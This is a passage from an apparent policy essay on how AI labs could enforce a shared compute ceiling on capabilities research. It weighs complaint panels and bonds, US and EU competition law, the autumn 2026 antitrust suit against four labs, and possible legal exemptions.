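The PMCPA's charges could also bias it. It collects a charge in a dispute between companies whoever loses, but when a doctor complains, it collects one only if it finds a breach. There is no sign that this affects its rulings, and the share of cases with a breach fell from 74% to 58% in two years. Still, labs would do better to pay their panel fixed dues, so that it earns nothing extra by finding a breach.

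Labs also couldn't rely on the complainant to gather the evidence, as the British model does. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* notes that the PMCPA isn't an investigative body. It rules on what the two sides submit, and the complainant has to show that a breach is more likely than not. A drug company can do that with a copy of a rival's advertisement, but a lab would need its rival's compute logs, which it has never seen.

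A rival lab can provide leads. It may hear from a contractor that another lab has rented 20,000 chips, or hire an engineer who worked on a project with a misleading name. Such leads would be especially valuable for finding work on outside compute. An agreement could let any lab pass on a tip in confidence and without a bond, and let the auditor decide whether to investigate. A lab that wanted a formal ruling would have to put up the bond. The auditor would need to reject weak tips quickly. The PMCPA dropped 92 of the 192 complaints against drug companies in 2025 before ruling on them, mostly because they lacked evidence or fell outside the code.

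Formula One similarly lets teams complain about a rival's spending but gives them no vote on the outcome. Labs should go a little further and keep competitors out of decisions about the penalty. The British system doesn't fully do this, because only the trade association's own board can suspend or expel a member. In 2016 it suspended one company for 12 months after staff had lied to the PMCPA. A company can also refuse to accept the PMCPA's authority, but the complaint then goes to the state regulator. A lab that left a compute agreement would face no regulator with power over its research budget.

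Rivals who receive none of the fine still gain from a successful accusation, because they win some of the offender's customers. That smaller reward may sometimes be too little to justify accusing. If a cash fine moves business worth only $10 million to the accuser, no lab will spend $20 million on a formal accusation, even if it is certain to win. In that case, the panel could refund the cost of successful accusations and pay nothing more, which would make accusing worthwhile again for a lab with strong evidence. A bond of $7.5 million would then be enough to hold the threshold at 73%.

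## Does competition law allow rivals to punish one another?

Even if a panel kept rivals out of its decisions, it would still be enforcing an agreement among competitors to hold back their own products. Such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. If it is, courts won't enforce its bonds and penalties, and even labs that complied could owe damages to their customers.

### Two tests for agreements between competitors

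Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US competition statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any business contract, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement without weighing its benefits. Courts reserve the rule for agreements of a kind that nearly always harms competition, such as price fixing. Competitors who fixed prices can't defend themselves by showing that the prices were fair.

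Under the rule of reason, a court looks at the agreement's effects on competition. The plaintiff must show substantial harm in a particular market. The defendants can then point to benefits, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can answer that a milder restriction would have achieved them. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the choice of test often decides the outcome.

Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive, because people who paid too much or got too little can recover three times their loss. Suppose 30 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less. They lose $360 million a year, so the damages are $1.08 billion for each year of the slowdown. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the participating labs, whether or not that lab had kept to the ceiling, and it couldn't make the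 others contribute.

### Is a compute budget an output restriction?

Agreements among competitors to limit output normally fall under the per se rule. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production, and that a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output.

A ceiling on capabilities R&D is an unusual output restriction, though, because the labs would be restricting innovation. When Larsen and Dean's hypothetical lab slows its research, the share of its compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Customers would get more access to today's models but wait longer for better ones.

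In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American car makers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled, so no court ruled on whether an agreement to slow research is illegal per se. Labs that agreed to cap AI research could argue that it isn't, since the Supreme Court has said that judges should apply the per se rule only to restraints they know well, and no court has judged a cap of this kind. The argument is respectable, but a lab's lawyers couldn't promise that it would succeed.

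Limits on the use of a shared benchmark or evaluator carry much less legal risk than a compute ceiling. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a college sports league's limits on televised games because teams have to agree on some rules to have a league. A benchmark likewise needs rules to measure anything. If the organiser sets the limit itself, as ImageNet's did, there may be no agreement among rivals to challenge.

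Holland & Knight think a court would view labs more favorably if they agreed to invest jointly in safety research while each decided its own development timeline. But that arrangement would leave the labs with no shared compute or evaluation budget to enforce.

### Can labs argue that competition is too dangerous?

The leading case on safety as a defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for a job on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without considering whether the claim was true, and, as Felstead recounts, called it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and engineers couldn't reopen the question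 for their own industry.

The labs would be making much the same argument. They could try to present it as a benefit to competition by saying that a ceiling gives customers safer models and that safety is part of quality, since better quality can count as such a benefit under the rule of reason. But a customer who wants a safer model can already choose a more careful lab. The ceiling is meant to protect people from accidents at every lab, including people who have never used a chatbot, and that is a benefit to the public rather than to competition.

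Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with AI labs than with engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Experts disagree about how much the 1978 decision restricts agreements to slow AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed competition specialists about such agreements for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One answered that the decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and that doing so would open competition law to every other social goal. Another thought that the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation.

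### When is a sanction a boycott?

Punishing a lab for exceeding the ceiling might be illegal even if the ceiling itself were legal. When competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, it is called a group boycott, and some group boycotts are illegal per se.

The dress designers in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) had built an enforcement system much like one that AI labs might want. Other manufacturers were selling cheap copies of their designs, which had no copyright protection, so the designers formed a Guild whose members agreed not to supply any shop that stocked copies. Inspectors visited shops, and a tribunal decided whether a disputed dress was a copy. The Guild also audited its members' books and fined those who kept supplying a blacklisted shop, which discouraged second-order free riding, where members leave the punishing to others.

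The Supreme Court upheld an order against the whole scheme. It called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" that ran its own tribunals, and held that the FTC didn't need to hear evidence that the scheme was reasonable. Even if copying was unlawful under state law, the designers had no right to combine to punish it. Labs that combined to punish a rival could hardly count on a better result by showing that its research was dangerous. One difference in their favour is that the rival would have signed the agreement under which they punished it, whereas many of the Guild's targets had never agreed to its rules.

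*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned fair procedure. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Texas, had private telephone lines to several members of the exchange. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott unless securities law, which required the exchange to police its members, justified it. The Court found no such justification because the exchange had given Silver no notice or hearing.

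*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) is the most encouraging of these cases for the labs. A cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, formed to buy goods together, expelled one member without a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits. The Supreme Court reasoned that cooperatives need rules and have to enforce them, so it held that the expulsion wasn't illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. The lack of a hearing didn't change the test, because the cooperative, unlike the stock exchange, wasn't relying on a statute to excuse a boycott.

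Fair procedure therefore can't make an otherwise unjustified boycott legal. Labs should still give an offender notice, reasons and an appeal, since a careful process would make a court applying the rule of reason more likely to believe that they were acting for safety. If Congress gave the labs authority to police one another, *Silver* suggests that they would have to provide these protections.

The body that runs the agreement can be liable too. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), people with ties to a leading manufacturer used their positions on one of the society's safety committees to obtain a letter that cast doubt on a rival's boiler device. The manufacturer's sales staff then showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had gained nothing. An auditor or panel that let a lab misuse its rulings might also have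 to pay damages.

These cases give a rough idea of how US courts would treat the sanctions that labs might use:

| Response to an audit finding | Likely treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One lab decides alone to stop selling to the offender | Usually lawful | Companies may generally choose their customers |
| All labs refuse together | High risk, possibly illegal per se | Resembles the dress designers' boycott |
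| Labs get a cloud company or chip maker to cut the offender off | High risk, possibly illegal per se | Takes away something the offender needs to compete |
| A shared benchmark or evaluator suspends the offender | Probably rule of reason | Riskier if customers or governments insist on that evaluator |
| The offender forfeits a bond or part of its next ceiling | Depends on the budget | A court won't enforce a penalty for breaking an illegal agreement |
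| Other labs match the breach | Usually lawful | They are competing harder |

The legally safest joint response to a breach is therefore for the other labs to match it, though this also does the most to revive the race. Matching gives customers better models sooner, which competition law does not prohibit. But an agreement about who may match, by how much and for how long would still be part of the agreement to hold back.

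### Enforcement as evidence

A plaintiff under section 1 must prove that competitors made an agreement. Felstead argues that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, would also give a plaintiff proof of the agreement and its terms.

This matters most for informal arrangements. If six labs publish a signed contract, nobody will dispute that they agreed, and the argument will be about whether the contract is reasonable. Strong enforcement might then help the labs' defence a little, because a pause that nobody checks looks more like a pretext. But it would also remove any doubt that the labs were restricting output.

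Felstead compares the versions of Coordinated Pausing, the 2023 proposal in which labs stop work when a model fails a safety test, and finds that the legal risk rises with the labs' level of commitment. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement. It is highest if the labs sign a formal contract, because they promise one another to curtail supply. A shared auditor falls in between, because each lab has a contract only with the auditor, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work.

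A shared auditor for a compute budget would avoid that last problem, since a breach by one lab wouldn't change what the others are allowed to do. The labs would still have to explain why they all signed the same 20% ceiling. The natural explanation is that each signed because the others did, and courts can treat parallel contracts with one middleman as an agreement among the competitors.

Two recent cases about hotel prices show how uncertain this is. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal appeals court in July revived a suit against Atlantic City casino hotels that used the same pricing software. It found an agreement plausible because each hotel had allegedly supplied private data, knowing that its competitors did the same, and had largely followed the software's advice. But in August 2025, the appeals court that covers California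 had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, though the allegations differed somewhat. The Atlantic City ruling gives labs another reason to let only the auditor read their logs.

Even a voluntary pause carries some legal risk if a lab offers it on the condition that rivals pause too. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive proposed on a public call with investors that its only rival join it in ending a price war. The FTC treats an invitation to collude as a violation even if nobody accepts. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did so has a similar form, though a very different purpose.

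### "The antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work"

Several current and former officials reply that the labs are exaggerating the problem. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work" (quoted by Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary). Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, thinks existing law can deal with dangerous products. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

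Competition law probably allows much of what labs do together. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and nobody seems to have sued them for it. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law, and warnings about a flaw in a model or a new kind of misuse are very similar to that information. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that uncertainty alone can still deter companies. He suspects fear of regulators may be one reason the 2025 tests covered only public models.

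But Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement covers threat information and doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development, model capabilities or release dates. Companies normally compete on all of these, and on training investment too, so the legality of a compute ceiling is clearly among the unsettled questions. The officials' reassurance applies to sharing warnings and running joint tests. It doesn't show that labs may agree to do less research and punish any lab that does more.

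### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September, Amodei wrote that the US government need not take part in talks among the labs but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). A waiver for conversations would fall far short of permission to enforce a ceiling. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

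Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was hostile from the start. On 15 September he said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the labs wanted protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both.

The Justice Department, which shares responsibility for competition law with the FTC, was more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, said two days later that it was considering updating the 2014 statement to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he promised to meet any leading lab that had a concern and said none had asked to. That same week, however, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic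 and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The labs then seem to have asked for more than Amodei had proposed. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Neither agency appears to have granted a waiver or published rules for such agreements by early December. The Justice Department issued guidance on AI on 3 December, but Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, describes it as a memo on how companies should control their own AI systems and stay within the law.

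On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as xAI is now also known) in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the labs reached their agreement to slow down largely on 12 September, when the heads of the other companies publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from lab employees. They object to the agreement, not to a lab slowing down on its own, and argue, much as the Supreme Court did in 1978, that competitors may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous".

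The suit has at least two weaknesses. Publicly agreeing that everyone should slow down isn't necessarily agreeing to do it, and the labs had announced no shared limit. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had stifled innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers to Claude or ChatGPT would need evidence that better models would have reached them sooner. A formal compute ceiling would make both the agreement and the loss much easier to prove, particularly if the labs had published estimates of the delay.

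So far the court has dealt with preliminary matters. SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't decide whether the labs made an illegal agreement.

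Even a weak suit can discourage a lab from signing. Felstead notes that a lab's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow the federal agencies' policy.

### Four routes to a legal agreement

The routes differ mainly in whom they would stop from suing.

| Route | Who must act | Would it stop private suits? | Position in late 2026 |
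|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory mandate | Congress | Largely | Felstead saw no sign of one in June |
| Exemption | Congress | Yes, within its terms | Labs have asked, Ferguson is opposed |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | No, but it might persuade a court | Woodward has offered meetings |
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | No, but it might persuade a court | Agencies are rewriting their guidelines |

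Felstead considers a statutory mandate the cleanest solution. If a law set a compute ceiling, labs could comply without an agreement with their rivals. The labs may lobby together for such a law, because US courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the petitioners want less competition. A regulator would impose the penalties, so no lab would have to boycott another.

Informal approval from officials doesn't exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that this gave them no immunity, because they hadn't obtained approval in the way Congress required. A compute ceiling that labs added to the White House Accord would have the same problem, because the president's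 signature on a voluntary pledge doesn't change the Sherman Act.

An exemption would leave the agreement in private hands but protect it from lawsuits. Congress has passed limited versions before. A 2015 law allows companies to exchange information about cyber threats. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason and, if they notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss. But that act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, with a time limit and a public review. Such an amendment would fit a compute ceiling well if it also covered sanctions. Otherwise, labs could agree on a ceiling but might be unable to enforce it.

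The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements that serve national defence, under federal supervision, and use them as a defence in an antitrust case. The government sponsored such an agreement on medical supplies in 2020. For AI labs to use the Act this way, officials would have to agree that slowing American AI research helps defend the country, which the current administration seems unlikely to do.

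A business review letter is quicker to obtain than a law. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This usually takes months, but during the pandemic the department aimed to answer urgent health proposals within a week. A letter would suit the less controversial parts of a budget, such as a joint auditor or a common method for measuring compute. It would be less useful for the ceiling itself, because subscribers and states could still sue. The labs would also have to describe the agreement in detail, which would make those suits easier if the department's reply was unfavorable.

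Guidance could reach more companies than a letter. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over the dissent of Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were working on a new version. Felstead wants it to explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. An agency can announce when it won't sue, and its reasoning may persuade a judge, but the agency can't exempt anyone from a statute.

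Most members of the Chamber of Commerce's panel rejected an exemption and preferred guidance or letters. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Because of that risk, any exemption should be narrow and should expire. But the warning doesn't address Felstead's point about private suits. Labs that agreed to a ceiling and fined one another for exceeding it would need protection that only Congress can give.

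### European law

An American exemption wouldn't protect labs in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". A ceiling on capabilities R&D fits that description closely. An agreement that breaks the rule is void, so a lab couldn't collect a penalty under it. The European Commission can also fine each member up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. For a lab with revenue of $50 billion, the fine could reach $5 billion, more than the $4.4 billion penalty meant to enforce the agreement.

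In the closest European case, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in July 2021 for an agreement with Daimler on cleaning diesel car exhaust. All three had the technology to clean it better than the law required, but under the agreement they avoided competing to do so for more than five years. The Commission said this was the first time it had treated collusion as a cartel when it concerned only technical development, and not fixing prices or dividing up customers.

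Unlike the car makers, who held back a technology that would have made their products cleaner, the labs would hold back one that they consider dangerous. This difference would matter under the treaty's exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress. To qualify, an agreement must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave some competition in the market. The labs could plausibly claim that avoiding a disaster benefits consumers, but they might struggle to show that slower research counts as progress. The Commission accepted some of the car makers' technical cooperation as lawful, such as a common design for a tank's filler neck, so labs could probably standardise how they measure compute.

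Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but it paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. The US Justice Department also offers leniency to the first company that confesses. A lab that faced a multibillion-dollar penalty for exceeding its ceiling could therefore refuse to pay, report the agreement to the authorities, and leave the labs that had punished it to face the fines.
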